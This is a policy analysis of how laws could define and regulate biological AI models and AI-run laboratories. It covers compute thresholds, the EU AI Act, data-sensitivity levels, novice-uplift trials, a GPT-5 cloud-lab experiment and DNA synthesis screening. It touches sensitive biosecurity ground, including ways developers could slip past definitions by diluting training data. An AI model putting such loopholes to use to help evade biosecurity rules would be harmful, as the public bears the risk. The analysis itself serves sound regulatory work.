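A law could lower its general threshold to 10^24, but that would also cover every chatbot above that size. Compute also seems to be a worse guide to ability in biology than in language. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, perhaps even more so for the abilities that matter for misuse. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models at specific tasks. A small model trained on the right measurements could therefore be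 more dangerous than Evo 2, which is the main reason to include training data in the definition.

### The special rule in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 applied its reporting duties to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. These criteria were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

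The rule covered very few models at first. In Epoch AI's 2024 survey of nearly a hundred biological models, the one clear case was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company and so was probably not subject to an American reporting requirement. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. At the growth rate of the time, their successors would have crossed it in about a year. ESM3 crossed it in 2024, but Evo 2 was not released until February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

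A developer could work out the compute part of the rule before training, but the wording about data is harder to apply. "Sequence data" leaves out much of what biologists train models on. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* also counts the structures of molecules, measurements of their properties (including how well they cause disease) and data about cells. A model trained mostly on such measurements might not have fallen under the order, even though those measurements may be the most useful data for someone trying to make a pathogen more harmful.

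### A model that is 30 percent biological

The word "primarily" also causes a problem, because it can exclude a model trained with a large amount of compute on biological data. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which 3 trillion are DNA and protein sequences and 7 trillion are text and computer code. Training takes 6 × 10^24 operations in total. The biological data accounts for 1.8 × 10^24 of them, which is 18 times the order's biological threshold and over 80% of the compute used to train Evo 2.

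The order would probably not have covered this model. In ordinary use, "primarily" means more than half, so the special rule doesn't apply, and the model's total training compute is far below 10^26 operations. If the rest of the data was 25% web pages, 25% code and 20% scientific papers, the government could have argued that biology was the largest single category. But the company could have replied that the rest is all text, which would make text the largest category.

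Epoch AI noticed this gap soon after the order came out. Its example is Galactica-120B, a language model trained with over 10^23 operations on data that included gene and protein databases. The model probably fell outside the special rule because those databases were a minority of its training data. Epoch AI also calculated that the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, at about 200 amino acids each, make 1.4 trillion tokens. A model could be trained on all of them as part of a 10-trillion-token dataset, and only 14% of its data would be biological.

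The share also depends on how the developer divides DNA into tokens. Each token can be one DNA letter or several. Take a dataset with 6 trillion DNA letters and 4 trillion tokens of text. If every letter is a token, the data are 60% biological. If the developer groups the letters in sixes, the same DNA makes only 1 trillion tokens, or 20% of the total. A developer could also take a purely biological model out of the rule by adding slightly more text than DNA to its training data, which would require about twice the compute.

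A drafter could avoid most of this by counting only the compute spent on biological data:

biological compute ≈ 6 × parameters × biological tokens

The mixed model would then be far above 10^23, and adding more text would make no difference. But a chatbot trained with 10^25 operations would reach 10^23 if just 1% of its data were biological. Also requiring that at least, say, 10% of the data be biological would exclude most such chatbots and still cover a model trained on all the known proteins. This minimum would bring back some of the counting problems, but a developer would have to dilute its data much more heavily to fall below it.

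### A definition with two parts

In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, an article in the journal *Science*, proposed that regulators should start with models that meet either of two descriptions:

- models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data
- models trained with some lower amount of compute on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible

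As an example of sensitive data, they mention new data linking viral genes to traits that allow pandemic spread. They don't say how much lower the compute could be.

This definition drops "primarily" and depends on the quantity of biological data instead. It also includes structures. When applied to existing models, it is much narrower than the order's rule, as the table shows. The last two models in the table are invented.

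| Model | The order's 10^23 rule | The two-part definition |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Would be covered | Not covered, because it used too little compute and its data are public |
| EDEN, largest version | Would be covered | Probably not covered, because its data are private but not obviously sensitive |
| Mixed model, 30% biological | Not covered | Not covered, unless some of its data are sensitive |
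| Small model trained with 10^22 operations on new, sensitive virus data | Not covered | Covered, if the lower compute level is below 10^22 |

Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a narrow definition because a federal agency would have the covered models independently evaluated before release and could then restrict access to them, though with a presumption in favour of openness. The order had only required reports, so covering a harmless model was less of a burden. Bloomfield and colleagues also judged that the models of 2024 were still limited, and that regulating a broad range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They aimed to identify the models that pose the greatest risks without interfering with academic freedom.

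They expected the definition to change, and said regulators should have "sufficient, although not unlimited" flexibility to modify it, for instance to add models that run laboratory experiments.

Fine-tuning complicates both parts of the definition. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for the model, the predecessor of Evo 2, and then published its weights. Within weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but this showed that an outsider can add what a developer has left out, at a much lower cost than building a new model. According to Epoch AI's 2026 report, about one in five biological models is a fine-tuned version of another. To cover fine-tuned models, the sensitive-data part of the definition needs a very low compute threshold, or the law has to count the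 original model's compute too.

### Why the EU AI Act misses them

In the EU, a biological model's size matters only if the model is also general-purpose, and a delegated act can't change the definition of a general-purpose model. Under paragraph 17 of the Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

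Hopkins argues that the largest version of ESM3 already meets the guidelines' criteria. It has enough compute, and it reads and writes protein sequences, which biologists often describe as a language. The guidelines don't specify that the language must be human, and they mention "natural language" only in a list of examples that isn't meant to be complete. The Commission would therefore only have to confirm that protein and DNA sequences count.

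Qureshi and colleagues conclude from the same guidelines that ESM3 is outside their scope. They point to paragraph 19, where the Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. The paragraph mentions speech, which suggests human language. The guidelines also list models of weather or "physical systems" as too narrow, and a protein model closely resembles these.

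Qureshi and colleagues have the better reading of paragraph 17. If any string with a grammar counted as language, the Commission would have had little reason to say that no other type of output compares with language. Hopkins replies that ESM3 also communicates, stores knowledge and reasons in its own domain, but few people would need to communicate with it in protein sequences.

Her other route is more promising. Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the usual test can still, "exceptionally", be general-purpose if it has significant generality and does a wide range of distinct tasks well. This wording comes from the Act, which doesn't specify whether tasks within a single science can be distinct enough. ESM3 can predict structures, design proteins and describe what a protein does. Qureshi and colleagues add that one of the Act's recitals treats models with at least a billion parameters,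 trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, as general. Another recital lists text, audio, images and video as the typical material, which weighs against treating a biological model as general.

Hopkins suggests that even narrow biological models might qualify as general-purpose because one model's output can become another's input. That standard is too broad, since almost any program that produces data would meet it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the criteria for designation, but this does not settle the question. The annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, so the words may refer to a chatbot that can also read DNA.

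There is also a problem with the numbers. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download. But by their own figures it has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) = 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own service. The figure for the free version is about one-fifteenth of 10^23, so it would not meet the threshold in paragraph 17 even if protein sequences counted as language. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the free version because a malicious user could run it without any filter.

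They suggest four remedies. The Commission could read the Act's definition broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines so that generality within a specialised field is enough. The legislature could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model that isn't general-purpose. Or the EU could act through other laws, such as its export controls, which don't currently list biological models. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. Hopkins would rather have general guidance than case-by-case decisions, which may be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brings to the Commission's attention.

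Guidance has a limit, however, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the court decided that "general-purpose" excludes a model that handles only proteins, the Commission's designation and guidelines would both be invalid. Amending the Act is slow, but it is the only one of these changes within the Act that wouldn't depend on how a court interprets "general-purpose".

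Even if the rules were read to cover ESM3, at 10^24 operations its developer would have only the basic duties, mainly documentation, until the Commission designated the model. A developer that builds a model solely for scientific research can also claim an exemption, but Hopkins thinks ESM3's largest version doesn't qualify because the company offers it commercially.

### Sorting the data into levels

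A law that covers models trained on "especially sensitive" data needs a way to determine which data qualify. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by how much they are expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
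|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
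| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

The evidence for this approach comes from two models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Both did worse on tasks about viruses when their developers had removed certain viral data from the training set. Evo 2 improved again when some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal trained it further on human viruses. The training data therefore matter, at least for these models and tests.

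The proposal regulates access to data, but a law could also use its data levels to define covered models. For example, the law could cover any model trained on data at BDL-3 or above, regardless of compute. This would cover the hypothetical small model in the earlier table without anyone setting a compute threshold.

An independent Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create, would write the detailed rules and revisit them regularly. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would check their classifications by a guaranteed deadline. A definition tied to the data levels would change whenever the board moved a type of data up or down. The law would need a rule for models already trained on data that the board later moves up. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the restrictions lifted for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, so that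 scientists can share data quickly.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate, which people judge differently. Yet their own levels use the same word, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They acknowledge this and want the board to name the virus families, data types and quantities that belong at each level, which would take a lot of drafting.

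The levels would still miss several kinds of model. They apply only to newly created data, so anyone can keep training models on virus sequences that are already public. As drafted, the restricted levels cover only viruses, which leaves data on dangerous bacteria at BDL-0. The scheme also assumes that a model can predict how viruses behave only if it is trained on measurements of that behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict some of this behaviour from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if large models can generalise in this way. A model trained on no restricted data falls outside the definition, regardless of its capabilities.

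### Listing capabilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the models can do. Scientists and officials have debated for decades which laboratory research is "dual-use", meaning it could serve both good and harmful ends. The article takes the categories of research that US policy already singles out for review and gives a matching AI ability for each, such as designing a more transmissible form of a pathogen. It puts abilities that could lead to a pandemic first, because the damage from a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread is limited.

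Governments have often regulated biology through lists of named pathogens. Pannu and colleagues reject this approach for AI. Lists draw clear lines, but modern biotechnology can combine parts of many organisms, and an official who relies on a list may stop looking for dangers that aren't on it. The BDL proposal, which shares several authors with their article, partly returns to lists because a scientist classifying a dataset needs a clear answer, while a regulator testing a finished model can work with a more open question.

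Revising such a definition means updating both the list of abilities and the test scores that count as dangerous. Pannu and colleagues say that developers and policymakers must do this regularly, and that they should set each score and the consequences of crossing it before testing. Their list is illustrative, and when they wrote it, developers had fully achieved and validated only one of its examples.

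A DNA model is harder to test than a chatbot because it doesn't answer questions. Evaluators normally have to make a design in a laboratory to find out whether it works, and making a dangerous one could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for harmless substitute tests, but a model might do badly on the substitute and still do well on the real task. Test results also come only after training, so a law would still have to use training data or compute to decide which developers must test their models.

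Tests applied to one model at a time can also miss what models can do together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI systems may choose and operate specialised biological tools for people who lack the expertise. The general system and the tool might each fall below a threshold when assessed separately.

Access also matters, because restricting who can use a model makes it less dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks biological AI by capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. It presents the ranking as a rough guide rather than a validated score, so the ranking isn't yet precise enough to decide who has legal duties.

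### The burden on academic and open research

Scientists have good reason to worry about all of these definitions, because rules that require evaluations or restrict data would change how many academic groups work. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, and few universities have the compliance staff of a large AI company. Openness is also normal in the field. About 58% of these models come with open code for running them and 46% with open training data, while only 3.8% are available solely through a controlled interface. Outside the leading language models, only 1.4% of models have any documented safeguards.

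The burden depends heavily on the kind of definition. A threshold of 10^23 operations affects few university groups. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 training run in the high millions of dollars, and a group that can pay for that can probably pay for an evaluation. A definition based on sensitive data could cover a laboratory with three researchers and a small computer, so keeping the list of such data short is more important.

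Hopkins answers the objection by pointing out that only the most powerful models would face the EU's strictest duties, and that the Act exempts research. But the exemption depends on why a developer built the model, and an attacker can download an academic model as easily as a commercial one. If the exemption covered most university models, it would protect research but defeat much of the law's purpose.

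Controls on data can also delay research. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to human genetic data through committees, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this as a mistake to avoid. They want fixed deadlines, appeals to an independent body and public money for secure computing, so that small laboratories can comply. They also argue that controls on data could make it easier to justify releasing a model's weights, because outsiders couldn't get the data they would need to make the model dangerous. This works only for data that aren't public yet.

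A new definition comes too late to restrict access to models that are already open. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the Evo 2 team was sharing the weights, the code and the training data. If a regulator later lowered its threshold to cover Evo 2, it could ask the institute for an evaluation, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

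## Models that run laboratory experiments

A definition based on biological training data misses a system that learned mainly from ordinary text but can do biological work in a laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues gave this example in 2024 when they asked for a flexible definition. They wrote that officials might one day need to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments autonomously, even if developers had not trained them on biological data "directly".

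In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send their instructions over the internet. Either could do the practical work for somebody who lacks the skill to do it by hand.

Automation could also produce new training data. Bloomfield and colleagues reported that in 2024 researchers had no automated way to make and test new pathogens on a large scale, which limited what biological models could learn. They expected robotics to weaken that limit eventually. A general model that runs experiments could then help produce the sensitive training data that brings a separate biological model under the law.

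### What "not trained on biological data" means

Taken literally, the phrase describes almost no language model, because developers train these models on textbooks, scientific papers and web pages about biology. If a developer trains a chatbot with 10^25 operations and 2% of the training text is about biology, that text accounts for 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order.

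The order's biological rule would still have excluded the chatbot, because prose about biology is not sequence data and 2% is far from a majority. A law that covered models trained on any biological data would include this chatbot and nearly every other chatbot.

These models are general ones that have learned a lot about biology from text but were not trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences. A legislature that wants to cover them would do better to leave training data out of that part of the definition. Otherwise, a developer could argue for years about whether a textbook counts as "direct" biological data.

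### From chemistry robots to GPT-5

Bloomfield and colleagues cited Coscientist as an example, a system that Boiko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. It connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to laboratory robots and used them to carry out chemical reactions. In *GPT-Lab* (2023), another team let chemists without programming skills direct a robotic laboratory through a GPT model. The model's answers were often wrong, so the team had to add automatic checks and retries, which raised the cost considerably.

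*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a later and much larger experiment. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. The protein glows, so instruments can easily measure how much of it each mixture produces.

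GPT-5 designed plates of experiments, each testing 78 mixtures, with four tests per mixture. A program checked whether the robots could carry out each design. The robots then combined the ingredients, kept the plates at the right temperature and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In the first round it had no example recipes or earlier results, so it relied entirely on what it had learned in training.

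After six rounds over six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The six rounds alone account for 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, according to Smith and colleagues.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. This is a big improvement on the systems of 2023, but the team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some failed the automatic check. The low error rate therefore reflects the combined performance of GPT-5 and the checking program.

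### What people still did

Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also wrote all the protocols that controlled the instruments, so GPT-5 chose what went into each mixture but not how the robots handled it. When repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much, people tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and the DNA that the reactions used.

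How much of the saving came from GPT-5 is unclear. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but the team had just given the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that reported the previous record, as well as the better extract and DNA. The team also fixed the amounts of extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients, below those in the record recipe. The $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, and people did at least some of the retests in that format by hand.

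The result may not apply to other tasks either. Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, and six appeared in clearly visible amounts. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needs experienced operators. Mixing ingredients in different proportions is also a narrow task, and success at it doesn't show that a model could manage a long and varied procedure with living organisms.

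A general-purpose model that was not trained mainly on biological sequences directed thousands of biological experiments. OpenAI says the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its own safety framework.

### Novices with AI assistance

Regulators worry about AI systems that run laboratories partly because such systems might replace skills that most people don't have. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much language models help people without those skills, one in a physical laboratory and the other on a computer.

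In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials. The only instruction they gave was safety training and, before dividing participants into groups, a lesson in using language models.

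Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference, and the trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. When the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

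People with AI got further through most of the procedures. 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they finished about six days earlier. But the models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to order, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in computer-based tasks. The company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert results, novices with AI outperformed experts working without it. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

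Both studies used models from 2025, and their results may mean that those models could supply much of the knowledge but not the manual skill. An autonomous laboratory could replace some of that skill, which would make the small effect in the physical trial less reassuring. But neither study tested automation, and a novice using a cloud laboratory would also have to get past its staff, who might notice a suspicious request. There was no sign by late 2026 of a comparable physical trial with newer models.

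### Testing what a system can do

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a robotic system run by AI could make a harmless pathogen from scratch, as a safe substitute for testing it on a dangerous one. The threshold could be the share of steps that AI has fully automated:

share automated = steps the AI completes alone / all steps

The share of a laboratory procedure's steps that an AI completes is close to what regulators want to know, but it depends on how the evaluator divides the procedure. Suppose the procedure has 20 steps and the AI completes 12 of them, or 60%. If the evaluator splits one of those 12 into six smaller steps, the AI completes 17 out of 25, or 68%, though it hasn't changed. The law would need a fixed list of steps, which somebody would have to revise as laboratory methods change.

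An AI system can also automate a high percentage of the steps in an experiment but leave out the hardest ones. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 62% of participants grew cells, but only 6% completed the whole core sequence. A system that automated 90% of the steps might be nearly useless without a skilled person to do the rest, or it might need only somebody to carry plates between machines. Recording how much skill the remaining steps take, as well as how many there are, would help.

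Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as automation "by AI". In the GPT-5 experiment, robots did most of the physical work, but they followed protocols people had written. Counting every robotic step would give the model credit for Ginkgo's engineering. Evaluators could run the same laboratory with and without the model and count only the difference, or test every model in the same reference laboratory.

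The duties would normally fall on the model's developer, since the test measures what the model can do. If the ability comes mainly from another company's software, the duties should fall on the agent builder, the company that turns the model into a system that can act. The test would mostly exclude automated chemistry and materials research, but it could cover companies that make harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy, because automating that work takes many of the abilities the test measures.

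### Counting the connection

A law could instead apply whenever somebody connects a model to laboratory equipment. Such a connection is much easier to verify than a capability, and the agent builder knows about it before the first experiment. The model's developer may not know about it, especially if it has published the model's weights.

But most automated laboratories have nothing to do with pathogens. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) cites research on robots that make and improve light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals, and on a low-cost laboratory that optimises chemical reactions. A rule based only on a model's connection to a laboratory would cover a general model that controlled either of these. It would also have covered Coscientist and the GPT-5 experiment.

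A drafter could limit the rule to equipment that makes DNA or grows cells or viruses. That would exclude the nanocrystals and most chemistry but still cover many ordinary medical laboratories. It would not cover a person who carries out a model's instructions by hand, as the novices did. An agent builder might also avoid the rule by having an employee press a button to approve each batch.

Because a connection to laboratory equipment is weak evidence of danger, it suits a light duty better than a heavy one. The regulator could require agent builders to report which model they use, which laboratory they work with and what kind of equipment the model controls, and then choose which systems to test. A university chemist could tolerate filling in a form, but not a full safety evaluation for every new robot.

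### Regulating the experiment

The most direct approach is to apply the law to dangerous experiments, whoever or whatever plans them. The duties would fall mainly on the laboratory operator, which can refuse an order or stop the machines. The law would not cover work on nanocrystals or ordinary chemistry. The harmless work it did cover would mostly be research on serious diseases, such as studies that help develop a vaccine.

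An experiment-based rule also goes out of date slowly, because making a virus spread more easily is dangerous whether the plan comes from a scientist, GPT-5 or a model that doesn't exist yet. But it applies late. If a company publishes a model that can direct such work, the rule has no effect until somebody tries the experiment, and then it depends on the laboratory recognising the experiment and obeying the law.

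| Trigger | Who has the duties | When they start | Harmless work it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Usually the model's developer | After the test, ideally before release | Automated production of harmless viruses for medicine |
| Connection to equipment | Agent builder | Before the first experiment | Most AI-run chemistry and materials research |
| The experiment | Laboratory operator | When somebody proposes a dangerous experiment | Some vaccine and disease research, but hardly any chemistry or materials work |

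A law could use more than one of these triggers, since each places duties on a different company. A purpose clause that refers to pathogens could keep later updates from extending the law to models that run experiments on solar cells and paint.

### A mid-sized model in a cloud laboratory

Suppose a developer trains a general language model with 70 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.9 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

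The developer sells access to the model everywhere, including in California and the EU. Another firm, which does no training of its own, writes software that lets the model design experiments, order materials and run a third company's cloud laboratory. In tests on harmless organisms, the combined system does nearly all the work alone.

The interim conditions in Executive Order 14110 would not have covered the model. It was trained with 8% of the compute in the general threshold of 10^26 operations. That is 80 times the biological threshold of 10^23, but the biological threshold applies only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and this model was not.

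While the order was in force, the Secretary of Commerce could probably have covered the model by adding a test of laboratory ability to the technical conditions. With 70 billion parameters, the model was large enough for the order's broad description. It would also have had to be good at the dangerous tasks in that description, or easy to modify so that it became good at them, and a laboratory connection alone would not prove that. If the model had been covered, its developer would have had to report on it, but the agent builder and the laboratory would have had no new duties.

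California's SB 53 doesn't cover the model either, because its threshold is also 10^26 operations. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law, and it would have trouble recommending one that covers this model. The law's definitions are meant to follow the frontier, and a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is well behind it. The legislature could lower the threshold or add a rule on laboratory ability. A lower threshold would still not cover the agent builder, which trains no models.

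In the EU, the model counts as general-purpose because it generates text and its training used more than 10^23 operations. Its developer therefore has the basic duties. The stricter duties don't apply automatically, because its training compute is 20% below the 10^25 threshold and the model presumably can't match the most advanced ones.

The Commission could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 through a delegated act, but this would also cover models such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which has almost the same training compute, whether or not anybody connects them to a laboratory. Designation is a better fit because Annex XIII mentions autonomy and tools, though it doesn't specify whose tools count. If the Commission designated the model despite this ambiguity, the developer would have to assess risks that arise in a laboratory it doesn't control. If the agent builder then closed its service, the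 developer couldn't ask the Commission to reconsider until at least six months after the designation.

| Rule | Is the model covered? | Could the updater bring it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | No | Probably, if the model met the order's description of dangerous abilities |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, only the legislature could |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but only by the basic duties | Yes, by designation or a lower threshold |

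The EU is thus the only one of the three where an official could act against this model today without new legislation. The Commission would first have to find out about the laboratory connection. Neither the developer nor the agent builder has to announce it, so the Commission might have to learn of it from a journalist, a competitor or a member of the scientific panel.

The developer could also cross the EU threshold by accident. If it spent another 2.5 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning to make the model better at laboratory work, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25. The Act would then presume that the model poses systemic risk because of the amount of compute used to train it, regardless of what it had learned to do.

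The largest general models are almost always covered already. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations exceeds the thresholds in both California and the EU, even if nobody connects it to a robot. A laboratory trigger would therefore matter mainly for smaller models, and for the agent builders and laboratories that rules on model developers don't cover, regardless of the model's size.

### Computational work under the 2026 research policy

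The United States already regulates some dangerous experiments directly. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adopted on 20 July 2026, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could cause serious harm to society (United States Government, 2026). Examples include making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Research that might produce such a result needs review by an independent body before it can receive federal money.

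The policy still allows purely computational ("in silico") research, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign entities of concern. But if scientists propose to make or modify an agent based on a computer's design, the policy applies to that work as it would to any other.

The policy therefore permits using a model only to suggest designs. Once robots start to make the organism, the research is no longer purely computational, even if a model planned it. The lead scientist and the institution are responsible for meeting the policy's duties, and neither can avoid them by letting software choose the experiment. The model's developer has no duties under the policy unless it also does the research.

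Autonomous experiments could make those duties harder to carry out. Lead scientists must assess a project before they apply for money and keep assessing it as it proceeds. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who plans ten experiments can consider each one, but the laboratory tested 7,809 mixtures in the last round of the GPT-5 experiment, and nobody could have listed them in a grant application. If the work involved a pathogen instead of a harmless protein, the scientist would need software that stops the robots before they carry out dangerous gain-of-function research.

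The policy's main gap is private research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences has to assess all such research, including privately funded projects, and report risky ones. The government only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, so the cloud laboratory in the worked case could be outside the policy. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins.

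To keep the policy up to date, the White House science office must review it at least every four years and set up a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Four years is a long time in AI, but a list of dangerous outcomes needs revision less often than a compute threshold. The exemption for computational work is the part most likely to become outdated, because it assumes that a design is fairly harmless until somebody takes the difficult step of making it.

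### Screening DNA instead of models

Some scientists think governments should control the physical production of biological designs and leave the models alone. The biologists David Baker and George Church made this case in 2024, arguing that a design is harmless while it is only information. Making a designed virus usually requires synthetic DNA or RNA, and the companies that sell it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the design came from a biological model, a chatbot or a person, so regulators don't have to define a covered model.

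*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies started voluntarily screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the main groups of signatories). AI companies have an obvious interest in this rule, since its cost would fall on others, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* acknowledges. But leaders of American DNA companies, which would bear the cost, signed the letter too.

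On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

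The policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised. This matters for autonomous laboratories because some may make their own DNA. Ginkgo, for example, made its own DNA template for the GPT-5 experiment.

Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening but don't think it is enough. They replied to Baker and Church that no country required screening by law, that a rule for recipients of federal money leaves out the private sector, and that a determined attacker might obtain genetic material in other ways. They therefore also wanted governments to review models that could automate much of the work of making a virus.

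The new American policy addresses only part of this problem. Its penalties include up to five years without federal funding, but private laboratories that take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as saying that laboratories can also keep using older benchtop machines. The biologist Drew Endy calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

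Buyers could also get around a purely American rule by ordering from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. However, Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards even without a treaty, to keep their American customers.

When a model runs experiments, the laboratory can apply controls too. A cloud laboratory's operator sees the instructions before its robots carry them out, and can check the customer as a DNA supplier does. Ginkgo's system already rejected designs that its machines couldn't execute, and a similar program could hold suspicious designs for a person to examine. These checks would work even if the developer had published the model's weights and could no longer control their use, but not if the attacker owned the robots, which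 is the best reason to evaluate the models as well.

Screening still needs an adaptive definition, because somebody has to decide which sequences are dangerous. Under the new policy, NIST maintains the list of these sequences and the algorithm for identifying others. The Congressional Research Service reports NIST's warning that AI could design dangerous sequences that current tools don't recognise. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does as well as compare it with known pathogens, and NIST would have to keep improving its tests as the design models improve.

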